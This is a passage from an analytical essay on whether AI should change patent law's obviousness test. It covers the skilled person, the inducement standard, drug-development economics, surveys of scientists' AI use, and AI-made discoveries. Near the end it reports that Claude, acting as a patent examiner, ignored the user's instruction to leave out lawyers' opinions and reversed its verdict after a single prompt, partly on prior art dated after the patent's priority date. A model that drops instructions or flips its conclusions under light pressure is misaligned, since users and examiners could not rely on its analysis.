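Baker Botts, which sorted the replies, found that many prominent organisations disagreed with the drug companies and wanted AI to affect the level of skill. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, would consider how far AI has raised two of the *GPAC* factors, the speed of innovation and the sophistication of the technology. The High Tech Inventors Alliance thought that the spread of AI would generally raise the level of skill in fields where it enhances innovation. The Council for Innovation Promotion expected the same result because AI lets inventors consider prior art from more fields. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) predicted that the effects would vary by field and change over time.

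The Innovation Alliance argued that AI adds nothing, because the law already presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art. This is true only of AI that searches, not of AI that designs. Other commenters compared AI to calculators and computers, which merely extend human abilities, and concluded that the level of skill should stay where it is. Their comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because nobody would judge a 2024 engineering invention as if engineers still used slide rules. If AI is like the calculator, the level of skill should reflect it once engineers ordinarily have it.

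The patent office appears to have issued no guidance on AI and obviousness since, so those who wanted no new rule have, for now, got their way by default. In July 2025, a year after the comments closed, Baker Botts still described such guidance as a possibility. In November 2025 the office replaced its guidance on inventorship and, as Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026) report in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, described generative AI as a tool "analogous to laboratory equipment". That guidance concerns inventorship, not obviousness, but the analogy fits Romm's argument because the skilled person is assumed to have laboratory equipment.

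### Tools that few inventors can afford

Villasenor (2024) argues that tying the test to the latest technology would be unfair. No real person could read all of the prior art, but AI search tools let an inventor reach much of it. Villasenor prefers to say that these tools bring real inventors closer to the skilled person, who is already assumed to know all of the prior art, rather than that they increase what the skilled person knows and so make more inventions obvious. Otherwise the law would have to redefine the skilled person with each new search tool, and the most advanced tools may at first be costly and available to only a few.

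AI search tools help close the gap between a real chemist and the skilled person in patent law, because they supply knowledge that the law already assumes the skilled person has. AI that designs things does not close this gap, because it gives the chemist an ability that the law does not attribute to the skilled person until it becomes ordinary.

The part about cost does carry over, and Ni applies it to drug-discovery models. It is a good argument against assuming that the skilled person has the best available model, but not against assuming they have whatever most of the field uses. A high price does not rule out routine use either. Ni cites *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), in which the Federal Circuit accepted that a technique can be "arguably 'routine'" even if it takes extensive time, money and effort. Chemists routinely use many laboratory instruments that cost more than a software subscription.

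Villasenor's concern matters most when only part of a field uses AI. Suppose that the 40 largest of a field's 100 laboratories use a certain model and carry out 80 percent of the research. Most projects then have access to the model, although most laboratories don't. Fairness to small inventors suggests counting laboratories, but the inducement theory suggests counting projects, because it depends on whether someone would soon have reached the invention anyway, and the large laboratories probably would have. The *GPAC* factors do not indicate which count to use, and a court could defend either.

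### What the skilled person would have done with AI in Europe

The EPO's "would, not could" test gives European practitioners an extra argument. Carpmaels doubted in August 2026 that AI was yet a routine tool in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Even where it is, publications about AI models rarely give enough detail to rebuild them. Small differences in the training data, its labels or the model's parameters can change the output, so a skilled person who copied the inventor's approach might well get a different result.

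Carpmaels also distinguishes a prediction from an expectation of success. In the life sciences, the EPO typically wants experimental data before it accepts that something works. The firm therefore expects examiners to treat a predicted protein structure like other computer-generated evidence, as useful but probably not decisive.

The EPO may apply a lower "try-and-see" threshold where the skilled person can easily test a suggestion, and this exception could become important. Carpmaels thinks AI output will often be too unreliable for this, particularly when the model cannot explain it. But a chemist with cheap tests does not need an explanation. In the enzyme example, where one candidate in five works, running 20 tests makes sense even though each will probably fail. As testing becomes cheaper, the gap between what the skilled person "could" do and "would" do will narrow, except for claims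 to one particular molecule among many that would work.

Keltie, another firm of patent attorneys, is less worried by the comparison between the skilled person and AI. The skilled person of European case law has enormous knowledge but little initiative and needs prompting, so the comparison with an AI agent is fair. Keltie expects inventions to still pass the obviousness test where AI predictions are wrong. Its example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which usually gets the overall fold right but may lack the atomic precision needed to understand how an enzyme works. An applicant whose experiments contradict the model's prediction can offer the difference as evidence of an inventive step.

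This defence is clever because it accepts that the skilled person would use AI, then uses the model's mistakes as evidence of what that person would have expected. It will help fewer applicants as models improve, and AlphaFold2 already dates from 2020.

Neither firm supports its view with a decision in which an EPO appeal board treated AI as one of the skilled person's tools. Both argue from the general test, and an appeal board may still apply it differently.

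### How much turns on the level of skill

The dispute may matter less than both sides suppose. Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a patent-law blog's response to Abbott's article, observes that few cases seem to depend on how skilled the skilled person is. Courts disagree mainly about what it means for something to be obvious to that person. Substituting a more capable person, or a machine, would therefore have little effect. The post adds that the difficult part of many inventions is finding the problem, and that someone has to define the problem before a machine can work on it.

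In *The Ghost in the Patent System*, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen (2022) found 7,053 American court opinions that mention both patents and the skilled person, and trained readers to code a random sample of 690. For 500 of these, the readers also rated how thoroughly the court had dealt with the skilled person. In 318 of those 500 opinions, the court made at least one ruling on the subject, usually with little or no reasoning or evidence. Thorough treatment appeared in no more than 3 percent of opinions at either the trial or the appellate level. Courts rarely mentioned the factors for setting the level of skill. The most common factor, the type of problems that workers in the field meet, came up in just over 4 percent of the opinions that made a ruling.

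The two researchers also tested whether courts take more care with complicated inventions. In 580 opinions, they found no significant relationship between how far apart an invention's technical fields were and how much the court wrote about the skilled person. This gives reason to doubt that judges will work out what a chemist with a machine-learning model could do.

The level of skill may still matter despite these figures. If the parties agree on it, the judge has little to explain, and even a short passage in an opinion may have affected the result. The study also covers litigation, whereas examiners decide most applications and no court ever sees them. Its figures on appeals suggest that AI might make a difference to rulings on how the skilled person would behave. Appellate courts found a lower court's legal definition of that person wrong in less than 1 percent of the cases where they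 ruled on the subject, but in 16 percent they reversed on how that person would behave. Whether a chemist would have used an AI model, and what the chemist would have done with its output, are questions about behaviour.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen want judges to stop neglecting the skilled person and to define the person differently for different legal questions. Their findings complicate the case for leaving the test alone. Romm and the Intellectual Property Owners Association rely on courts and examiners to notice when a tool becomes ordinary, but courts may not notice if they rarely discuss the factors under which a new tool would be considered.

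A new instruction also might not help. The study found that references to the skilled person rose only from 1.45 per thousand words in the five years before *KSR* to 1.68 in the five years after, even though the Supreme Court had credited that person with more creativity in the decision. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but if a landmark decision changed so little, guidance from the patent office may not change much either.

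### The cost of ignoring common tools

Reformers reply that a test that ignores tools everyone has will grant monopolies on routine results. This is a strong objection to the view that AI should never affect the level of skill. A firm could use a common model to get a result that any competitor could have had within a week, then exclude those competitors for twenty years. *Flash of Inspiration* (Perritt, 2026) considers the opposite danger, that a skilled person with generative AI would find every invention obvious. That risk is a reason to be careful about which AI the skilled person is assumed to have, but it does not justify leaving AI out.

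Drug companies often file continuation patents, which draw new claims from an earlier application's description and keep its filing date. The law judges these claims by the tools of that date, so if the original application dates from 2015, a skilled person with the models of 2026 does not help a challenger. This weakens an example Ni uses to conclude that the skilled person "must by no means remain unaffected" by AI. In the example, a company could use AI to explore molecules close to one it has already patented and argue that the old description covers them too. The better safeguard is to check strictly whether the old description supports the new claims.

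Gene cloning is the reformers' best evidence against Romm's position that the test will absorb AI once AI is routine, because the test took so long to absorb cloning. Laboratories were cloning genes from standard manuals in the 1980s, but the Federal Circuit disregarded those methods in *Deuel* in 1995 and changed course only in *Kubin* in 2009, after *KSR*. Patents granted in the meantime could last for twenty years from filing. AI tools change much faster than cloning techniques did, so a delay of the same length would do more harm.

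But the legal obstacle that caused that delay is gone, and nothing in *KSR* or *Kubin* prevents an examiner from taking an AI tool into account as soon as the field ordinarily uses it. The examiner needs evidence of which tools were ordinary in a given field and year, and someone working through a single application is badly placed to collect it. The USPTO could survey laboratories and publish the results by field, which would answer one of the questions it asked in 2024 and require no change to the test.

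## The case for replacing the obviousness test

A survey of laboratories would show how easily an ordinary chemist could have made an invention, but not whether anyone needed the prospect of a patent to make it. Under the inducement theory, that need is the reason for granting a patent. Some reformers therefore want patent law to focus less on the skilled person and more on financial incentives. Abramowicz and Duffy (2011), in *The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, argue that courts should take seriously the line in *Graham* about "the inducement of a patent", which most lawyers treat as background. They would keep section 103 but reinterpret its words. Ni would go further and give AI-discovered drugs a different test.

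### Cheap searches and unguessable answers

To judge obviousness, courts usually ask whether a skilled person would have seen the solution. Abramowicz and Duffy argue that this test goes wrong when an answer is impossible to guess but cheap to find. Their main example is *Deuel*. The patent office thought that standard screening would find the gene within a few weeks, but the court focused on the enormous number of DNA sequences that could have encoded the protein. In a similar case two years earlier, the number was more than 10^36. Nobody could have deduced the right sequence, but screening made that unnecessary. Conversely, a list of ten candidates may take years to work through if each test is slow and expensive. AI will probably produce many more cases like *Deuel*, since a model can search far more molecules than a chemist could consider.

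The proposed solution is to read three words of section 103 in economic terms. "Obvious" would mean easily discovered, "person" would include a company, and "ordinary" skill would be the skill a field would have if patents did not exist. An invention would then be obvious if a company with that skill would have made and disclosed it without the hope of a patent.

Without patents, software firms would still hire talented programmers, because copyright and other advantages would pay for them. Drug companies would look more like today's makers of generics, with a few chemists to keep production running. Under this test, a drug-discovery model that laboratories bought only because they hoped for patents would not count as ordinary equipment, even if every laboratory had one. That avoids a circle in which patents pay for the tools that later make patents unavailable. But it also requires comparing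 the invention with the work of an industry that nobody has observed.

Written Description (2011) welcomed the article but said it probably stretched the quotation from *Graham*. The objection is fair, since the Court decided *Graham* by considering what a skilled person would have seen in the plow clamp, not what the clamp had cost to develop.

### A drug that costs $5 million to find

Suppose that finding a drug costs $100 million, and that a firm without exclusive rights would earn $20 million from its head start before copies arrive. The firm would lose $80 million, so it needs a patent. If AI cuts the cost of discovery to $5 million, the firm makes a $15 million profit from its head start and no longer needs a patent. But if the drug also requires $200 million of clinical trials, the firm must recover $205 million and needs exclusivity again, this time because of the trials.

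The same figures show how long the firm needs exclusivity. If each year of exclusive sales, including the one-year head start, brings in $20 million, then, ignoring interest, the firm recovers $5 million in three months and $205 million in just over ten years. At the old cost of discovery, it would have to recover $300 million, which would take fifteen years. AI has cut the exclusivity the firm needs by about a third but has not removed the need for it.

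The example leaves out time. Almost any invention would arrive eventually without patents, and almost none would arrive quite as soon. Abramowicz and Duffy therefore ask whether the prospect of a patent brings an invention forward by a substantial period. In their model, competing firms invent as soon as the reward covers the cost. A patent secures twenty years of profits and a head start secures two. The effect of the patent then depends on how fast the cost of inventing is falling:

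| Yearly fall in the cost of inventing | How much sooner the invention arrives with a patent |
|---|---|
| None | About 50 years |
| 6 percent | About 20 years |
| 20 percent | About 8 years |
| 95 percent | A few months |

A short formula reproduces these results. Let P be the value of the invention with a patent, L its value with only a head start, c the rate at which the cost falls and g the rate at which profits grow, both continuously compounded. The patent brings the invention forward by roughly

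T = ln(P/L) / (c + g).

With the model's interest rate of 6 percent and profit growth of 4 percent, P is about 8.4 times L, and the logarithm of 8.4 is about 2.1. If the cost falls by 20 percent a year, c is about 0.22 and T is 2.1 divided by 0.26, or about eight years. If it falls by 95 percent a year, c is about 3 and T is about eight months.

If AI cuts the cost of an invention from $100 million to $5 million within a year, making it affordable, a patent brings the invention forward by months, while the public may pay higher prices for most of two decades. Firms may also waste money racing one another for the patent. Once AI stops cutting costs so quickly, however, the remaining inventions will be those that cost more than a firm could earn from a head start over its competitors, and patents could again bring those forward by many years.

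### Paying for the trials

The $200 million is an assumption. Ni collects estimates of the whole cost of a new drug, and the highest is about fourteen times the lowest. PhRMA gives an average of $2.6 billion and ten to fifteen years. The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that companies spent about $430 million per approved drug before human trials and $965 million on the trials, not counting the cost of capital. The $430 million includes animal testing as well as discovery, so most of the cost would remain even if discovery were free.

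A firm also has to pay for the candidates that fail. If 12 percent of the candidates that enter trials win approval, it needs about 8.3 candidates for each success. At $5 million each, finding them costs about $42 million, already more than the $20 million from the head start.

Abramowicz and Duffy think a patent must speed up the arrival of the working product, not just a description on paper, so the cost of the trials should count even when the patent is on the molecule. They also worry about what they call speculative patents, which describe something that later technology will make practical but contribute little towards making it so. Their example is a 1998 application for small previews of documents on a computer screen, filed when most computers may have been too slow to make the feature useful.

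AI-designed molecules don't fit this scheme well. In the example, discovery accounts for $5 million of the $205 million total, or 2.4 percent of the cost. The prospect of a patent makes the trials worth running, so the molecule could pass the inducement standard. But the patent goes to whoever files first on the molecule, and that filer may have no plan to test it. A company could file on a thousand designs and wait for someone else to pay for the trials.

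Regulatory data exclusivity rewards companies for testing drugs. A generic manufacturer normally gets approval by showing that its product matches the original and relying on the original company's trials as evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Data exclusivity prevents that reliance for a set period after the original drug is approved. In the United States, the period is five years for a drug with a new active ingredient and twelve for a biologic, a medicine, such as an antibody, made from living cells. The protection does not depend on whether the molecule was obvious, and because it starts at approval, trials do not use it up as they use up a patent's term.

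Data exclusivity is weaker than a patent in that a rival may still run its own trials. AI makes this weakness more important, because a rival with a good model could quickly design a similar molecule to test. The fixed periods also match actual costs only roughly. At $20 million a year, five years would bring in $100 million, less than half of what the firm in the example must recover, while twelve years would bring in $240 million. Still, if discovery becomes cheap but trials remain expensive, lengthening data exclusivity is a more direct answer than granting patents on molecules that were easy to find.

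### Judging drugs by "inventive commercial viability"

Ni also starts from the cost of trials but would address it within patent law. Once AI tools in drug discovery are common and very advanced, Ni would replace non-obviousness for these drugs with a new requirement, "inventive commercial viability". A molecule would have to be a real technical advance and have a prospect of reaching patients.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, would assess the science. Companies that rely on AI would disclose the model's design, training data and training method in return for a faster review. The FDA would compare the molecule with similar ones in its records, then review the company's application to begin human trials, which by law takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. It would pass selected findings to the patent office, which would make the final decision.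 Ni prefers this arrangement because companies already give the FDA far more data than they give patent examiners, and the FDA has more of the expertise needed to evaluate it.

However, permission to begin human trials is weak evidence that a drug will reach the market, since most drugs that get it fail. Commercial viability also doesn't show that a company needs a patent. A drug with guaranteed sales and cheap trials would be very viable, and its maker might develop it without a patent. Ni's requirement would usefully filter out patents on molecules with no commercial prospects, but it would still allow patents on drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

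The word "inventive" also brings back much of the original problem. Ni suggests that the patent office could accept the FDA's view of a molecule's inventiveness or develop its own benchmarks, but does not say how large an advance must be. Comparing molecules by their measured properties would be more concrete than imagining what would be obvious to a chemist with an AI model, but a large improvement could still have been easy to find.

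Ni also acknowledges that the proposal is mainly a way to examine patents fairly and would not by itself do much to promote innovation or public health. It would give companies a reason to show data to the government, but would not make them share it with one another. Secrecy is a further problem, because the FDA must protect confidential data while the patent office must publish information that bears on patentability. Ni notes that the FDA can already share confidential data with other agencies under written agreements, and suggests that Congress could exempt the data from publication.

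### Using the evidence courts already accept

A less drastic course is to keep the test and rely more on evidence of what happened around the invention. If others tried and failed to solve the problem, for example, the solution was probably not obvious. Abramowicz and Duffy discuss a socket wrench that let the user release the socket with one hand. In 1983 Judge Richard Posner held the patent invalid, reasoning that someone would soon have made the wrench anyway, but the full appeals court vacated that decision. The main elements had been public since 1928, yet nobody combined them for thirty-five years. That delay is good evidence of difficulty because tools had not changed much in that time. AI can make old failures irrelevant by giving inventors better tools.

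Suppose that chemists failed for thirty-five years to block an enzyme, then succeeded within months of getting a better model. The delay looks the same, but it ended because the model made searching much easier. Several competitors may succeed at once, which Ni thinks would weaken the evidence further. Courts should therefore give weight to failures that came after the tool was in ordinary use, and very little to earlier ones.

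Unexpected results are another traditional sign that an invention is not obvious. An applicant may show that a drug works much better than anyone had reason to expect, although surprise will be harder to prove when a model has predicted the result. Ni sees more promise in an unexpected property of a different kind, such as a painkiller's not being addictive, because current models are poor at optimising many properties together, but this will help only until the models improve. Mark Lemley, a legal scholar whom Ni cites, argues that even an astonishing result should not make an invention patentable if it was already obvious to try.

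Even so, unexpected results fit the inducement theory better than they seem to. A search that costs $5 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success is worth starting only if success would bring in at least $50 million, well above the $20 million from a head start. Uncertainty can therefore make a patent necessary even when the search is cheap. The relevant risk is the one apparent beforehand, so an extra benefit that nobody was seeking should count for little.

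Another option is Abbott's proposal to test whether an AI can regenerate the invention. Ni doubts that this would work well for drugs, because the real inventors often have private data that the test could not use, and nobody knows how many attempts to allow. The test may be more useful for estimating the cost of discovery. If an independent user can find the molecule for $50,000 with tools and data available on the filing date, a claim that discovery cost $50 million looks doubtful. The test would not measure the cost of clinical trials.

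Shortening the patent term for AI-generated inventions is a possible compromise, but if the aim is to match the reward to the cost, it makes more sense to shorten the term for products that need little testing. AI should make inventing cheaper, but the need for exclusivity depends on the whole cost of bringing a product to market, and a drug designed by a machine goes through the same trials as one designed by a chemist. If the term were ten years from filing and development took twelve, the patent would expire before the first sale. A shorter term for AI-generated inventions would also give applicants a strong reason to exaggerate the human contribution.

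### When faster rivals discourage risky research

So far, the example has assumed that the head start is worth $20 million, but AI helps rivals too. If they can match the drug in three months instead of a year, the head start is worth only $5 million, which just covers the cheaper discovery. If it were worth any less, the inventor would need a patent even without trials. AI lowers both the cost of inventing and the reward for being first, and the case for fewer patents depends on the cost falling faster than the reward.

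In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model invention as the combination of existing ideas, some close together and some far apart. One of their examples is the use in medical screening of algorithms that had sharpened blurred images from the Hubble telescope. In the model, distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances and open up more opportunities for later researchers. AI performs a given share of research tasks, which makes every combination easier and helps proportionally most with distant ones.

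A successful firm has a monopoly until someone else innovates. If its yearly profit is π, the interest rate is r and rivals displace it at a yearly rate H, the monopoly is worth

V = π / (r + H).

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a monopoly with a displacement rate of 5 percent a year is worth ten years of profit. Raising the displacement rate to 20 percent reduces its value to four years of profit. A bold success faces a higher risk of displacement because the opportunities it creates attract the rivals who will replace it.

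In the main simulation, firms try more distant combinations as AI takes over more tasks, up to about 80 percent of them. Beyond that point, the threat of displacement outweighs AI's help and firms return to safer projects. With parameters that make displacement easier, the turning point comes at about 25 percent. The reversal disappears if distant discoveries create no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones do. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

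Bazzichi and colleagues infer that longer-lasting protection may encourage more radical research, because a firm that expects to keep its monopoly for longer can take on a project with worse odds and a bigger payoff. But none of their simulations varies the length of a patent. The closest one makes AI steadily more expensive relative to labour, which keeps some rivals out. In that simulation, monopolies last longer and firms take on more distant projects, but innovations arrive less often and knowledge grows more slowly.

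The result is also difficult to apply to patents because firms in the model lose their monopolies to better products, not to copies. A longer patent would prevent that only if its claims were broad enough to cover the improvement, and such broad claims might also block the follow-up research that made the original discovery so valuable. The model is a reason to be careful about denying protection to risky work, but it does not show that a longer term for every patent would help.

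### What a court would have to find out

The usual objection to the inducement standard is that nobody could administer it. The US Federal Trade Commission reached that conclusion in 2003, after hearing from scholars who thought the standard was right in theory. Courts have little practice with the economic questions it raises. Abramowicz and Duffy searched the Federal Circuit's decisions since 1982 and found at most six that openly used economics to decide whether an invention was obvious. Even specialists find it hard to estimate drug companies' costs, and a judge would also have to estimate what firms would have earned if there were no patents.

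They answer that judges need not do the whole calculation. Judges could keep the familiar test and add a few signs that a patent was unnecessary, such as a recent collapse in the cost of inventing, a sudden rise in demand, or several firms arriving at the same product without seeking patents. High expected research costs would count in the applicant's favour. This is much more practical than estimating profits case by case, and AI would often cause the kind of collapse in costs that a court could recognise. It would also bring the inducement standard closer to the test it is meant to improve, because courts would again need to know which tools had become available and when.

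Applicants could try to inflate their costs. Abramowicz and Duffy foresee inventors running needless experiments to make a discovery look difficult. Partly for this reason, they would consider what the work should have cost a competent firm instead of what the applicant spent. AI adds another way to inflate costs, because a company that owns a model can charge its own research division any price for using it. If the model is for sale, the price that outside customers pay would be a better guide. Congress could not simply legislate around these difficulties, because international treaties limit both shorter patent terms and special tests for particular technologies.

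The result also depends on whose head start the court considers. Suppose a large drug company would earn $20 million from being first, because it already has factories and a sales force, while a start-up would earn $2 million. If discovery costs $5 million, the large company would invent without a patent and the start-up would not. Abramowicz and Duffy ask whether anyone would probably have made the invention without a patent, so the court would refuse the start-up's patent. The large company could then copy the product and keep most of the profit.

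## How widely researchers use AI and what it can invent

The dispute over the obviousness test depends partly on whether ordinary researchers now use AI, and whether AI leads to inventions that skilled people would not make without it. If few researchers use AI, or if it only speeds up work they would have done anyway, the law can stay much as it is. The evidence on use is now fairly good for scientists in general but thin for any single field.

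### Who uses AI, and for what

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. They also studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures. Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. Another 31 percent used it frequently, and 7 percent rarely or never did (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

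The true figures are probably lower. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. With 637 respondents, the margin of error from chance is about four percentage points either way, but a skewed panel could shift the result much further. If daily users were twice as likely as others to take part, their real share would be about 30 percent instead of 47.

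Fifteen of the study's 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to researchers and benefit if it looks popular and useful. The scientists themselves estimated the headline saving of nearly seven hours a week. Still, the study includes results that are unfavourable to AI. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and some reported a shift towards safer questions. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

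Surveys from outside the AI companies also find wide use. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a worldwide survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Only 27 percent thought they had adequate training. That matters for the level of skill, because a widely available tool adds less to what an ordinary worker can do if few people can use it well. *Who Uses AI in Research, and for What?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers at two leading German research organisations, the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies. They used AI widely, often for primary and creative tasks. But they disagreed about its long-term effect on breakthrough innovation, according to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025).

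Corporate researchers are more relevant to patents, but the evidence on them is weaker. For *Corporate Researcher of the Future*, the publisher Elsevier surveyed only 122 of them, and a third had not yet used AI at work (Williams, 2025, *One in three corporate researchers have yet to use AI tools*). With so small a sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two fifths. In 2026, Research Solutions, a company that serves the research market, surveyed more than 400 people in universities and companies, and 58 percent of them used AI at least daily (Library Learning Space, 2026). The two surveys differ in date, audience and questions, so they can't be combined into a trend.

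Use also varies by industry. ZEW Mannheim's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* covers about 1,500 German firms. Almost 60 percent of those in the information economy gave their staff generative AI, compared with 30 percent in manufacturing. These figures are for firms rather than researchers, but they suggest that a machine-tool designer may not have the same AI tools as a programmer. Researchers probably use AI more than the workforce as a whole. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month.

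None of this shows that researchers invent with AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When the scientists were exploring directions, they often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three authors work for or with OpenAI. The study can't show how common such use is, because everyone in the sample already used ChatGPT. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with its own model, can't show this either.

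Specialised models matter more to obviousness than general chatbots do, because a chatbot that summarises papers does not make new molecules obvious to a chemist. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants. For an application filed in late 2026, an examiner could reasonably presume that a skilled person in most sciences had a general-purpose model for reading, analysis and code. To presume that the person also had a molecule-design model, the examiner would need evidence from that field. Britain may soon have some evidence of this kind. RAND's *AI in research* describes a national survey, designed by the UK Metascience Unit and RAND Europe, that covers several categories of AI across the whole research process.

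### What AI has found, and how much people did

In May 2025, MIT disowned a 2024 paper on a materials laboratory, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The paper had seemed to be direct evidence of what AI adds to invention. The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, in which people and machines divided the work in very different ways.

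*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, 2026) mentions several discoveries made with AI. One is halicin, an antibiotic that a team at MIT identified in 2020. The researchers first measured how about 2,300 compounds affected the growth of a bacterium and trained a model on the results. The model then ranked thousands of existing molecules, and the researchers tested the most promising ones. Halicin was already known from work on diabetes, so the discovery was a new use for an old molecule. People chose the bacterium, produced the training data and did the testing.

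Another team used models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The AI wrote the designs itself instead of picking from a list. The researchers chose a natural virus as the template, filtered the designs and built about 300, of which 16 worked. A hit rate of about 5 percent is impressive for a whole genome, but nobody could have expected any particular design to work.

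Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. AI helped the company both choose the protein to block and design the molecule, but its scientists still had to make and test the candidates. In 2025 the company published results from a trial with 71 patients. In materials science, software can now predict millions of new crystal structures, as Tomašev and colleagues note, but someone still has to try to make a crystal to find out whether it can exist and is useful.

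Algorithms are easier to validate, because a computer can check them. *Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 Google DeepMind discussion of AI research agents, called validation the biggest question that AI-generated ideas raise for policymakers and funders. The company's own AlphaEvolve system needs no laboratory. A language model proposes changes to a program, a second program scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips. Engineers chose the problems and decided how to score the answers.

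The case with the smallest human share is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, better algorithms could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor, for example from n to n/10. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, disproves it. OpenAI released such a refutation by its AI on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic then posted its own, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

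Human theorists had posed the question more than twenty years earlier, and many had built further results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. This is good evidence that AI can find something that skilled humans had not. It is much weaker evidence about the tools an ordinary worker has, because the Claude model was not on sale. However, two companies' systems found the result in the same month, which suggests that anyone with equally good tools would have found it too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which illustrates how easy an answer can look once it is known.

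Neither company could patent the theorem. European law excludes mathematical methods "as such", and American courts treat them as abstract ideas. A technical application of a faster algorithm, such as a new way to check chip designs for faults, might qualify.

### Perritt's flashes of insight

Perritt thinks some inventions are out of AI's reach and illustrates the claim with two inventors. Thomas Edison had scores of young assistants try everything until something worked. Nikola Tesla said the idea for an alternating-current motor came to him in a sudden vision during a walk in a Budapest park in 1882. According to Perritt, AI can do what Edison's assistants did but can't have Tesla's vision. A language model learns statistical relationships from what people have written, and when a true flash of insight occurs, nobody has written about it yet.

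Perritt advises drafting claims around the parts of an invention that came from sudden insight, because an examiner will find it hard to trace a path to them from the prior art. Perritt does not propose that inventors should win by testifying to that insight, since section 103 disregards how they made the invention.

Nobody had written about Edison's successes beforehand either, which weakens the argument. If a model could never reach an idea missing from the written record, it could not make new inventions by experiment, yet Perritt accepts that it can. The relevant question is whether a model can reach the idea from what is in the record. Perritt cites, but does not answer, a 2003 article by the psychologist D. K. Simonton, who argued that scientific creativity itself behaves like a partly random combining of existing ideas.

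Halicin, the bacteriophages and AlphaEvolve all fit Perritt's picture of AI as a tireless Edison, because each involved many candidates and a way to sort them. The 3-SAT algorithm is harder to fit. The machine had no list of candidate algorithms to work through, and the answer contradicted what many experts had assumed. Perritt could reply that the model must have tried many approaches and kept the one that worked. That may be right, but then a machine's search can produce what looks from outside like a flash of insight, and an applicant whose idea came on a walk has no special protection.

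The argument is stronger for inventions that consist mainly of noticing a problem, such as the second coating in the omeprazole litigation. In most of the AI cases, people decided which problems were worth solving. But the scientists in the OpenAI study often asked the AI what to investigate.

Perritt also describes inventing a drone to protect farm animals with the help of four chatbots, and identifies three possible flashes of insight. The first was that detecting a predator resembles what two of Perritt's earlier drones did. The second was to look for anything that doesn't belong to the flock, which avoids the need to recognise a fox. The third was to detect heat instead of relying on pictures. But Perritt's question to the chatbots already asked whether one could look for something not of the flock, and suggested infrared sensors. The episode therefore can't show that the chatbots would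 have failed to come up with these two ideas on their own.

In a second trial, in June 2025, Perritt asked Claude about two pieces of William Shockley's transistor work at Bell Labs. One was a 1948 paper on the field effect, in which an electric field controls the current through a semiconductor. Claude answered that a patent based on this paper would have been obvious, because Julius Lilienfeld had patented the principle in 1930. The other was Shockley's patent on the junction transistor, which has three semiconductor layers and works differently. Claude answered that this patent was probably not obvious over Lilienfeld's patent and a similar one by Oskar Heil. Perritt attributes the junction transistor to a sudden insight, so the answers seem to support the theory.

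They don't support it much. The transistor is among the most written-about inventions of the twentieth century, and Claude had learned its history in training before it looked up more on the web. It favoured the junction transistor partly because the device went on to solve manufacturing and reliability problems. It also counted Bell Labs' failure to seek a patent against the field-effect work, although Perritt had told it to leave out the lawyers' opinions and give its own analysis. A skilled person in early 1948 could not have known most of this. Claude was also grading inventions that Perritt had named, so the trial did not test whether a model could have thought of the junction transistor.

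The transistor is also a doubtful example of a flash of insight. By Perritt's own account, Shockley had been thinking about semiconductor amplifiers since 1939 and predicted the junction transistor's behaviour mathematically before building it. Machines are good at that kind of calculation.

### How well models judge obviousness

Perritt is more impressed by Claude as an examiner and thinks it comes close to writing an acceptable rejection, but the article's example is less encouraging. Perritt gave Claude a patent on a liquid-crystal display with a priority date of November 2002. Claude first concluded that the patent would probably survive. When told to find its own prior art, it searched again and decided that the invention was obvious, based partly on patent documents from 2005, an error over dates that Perritt acknowledges. The reversal is just as worrying, because it took only one prompt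 from the user.

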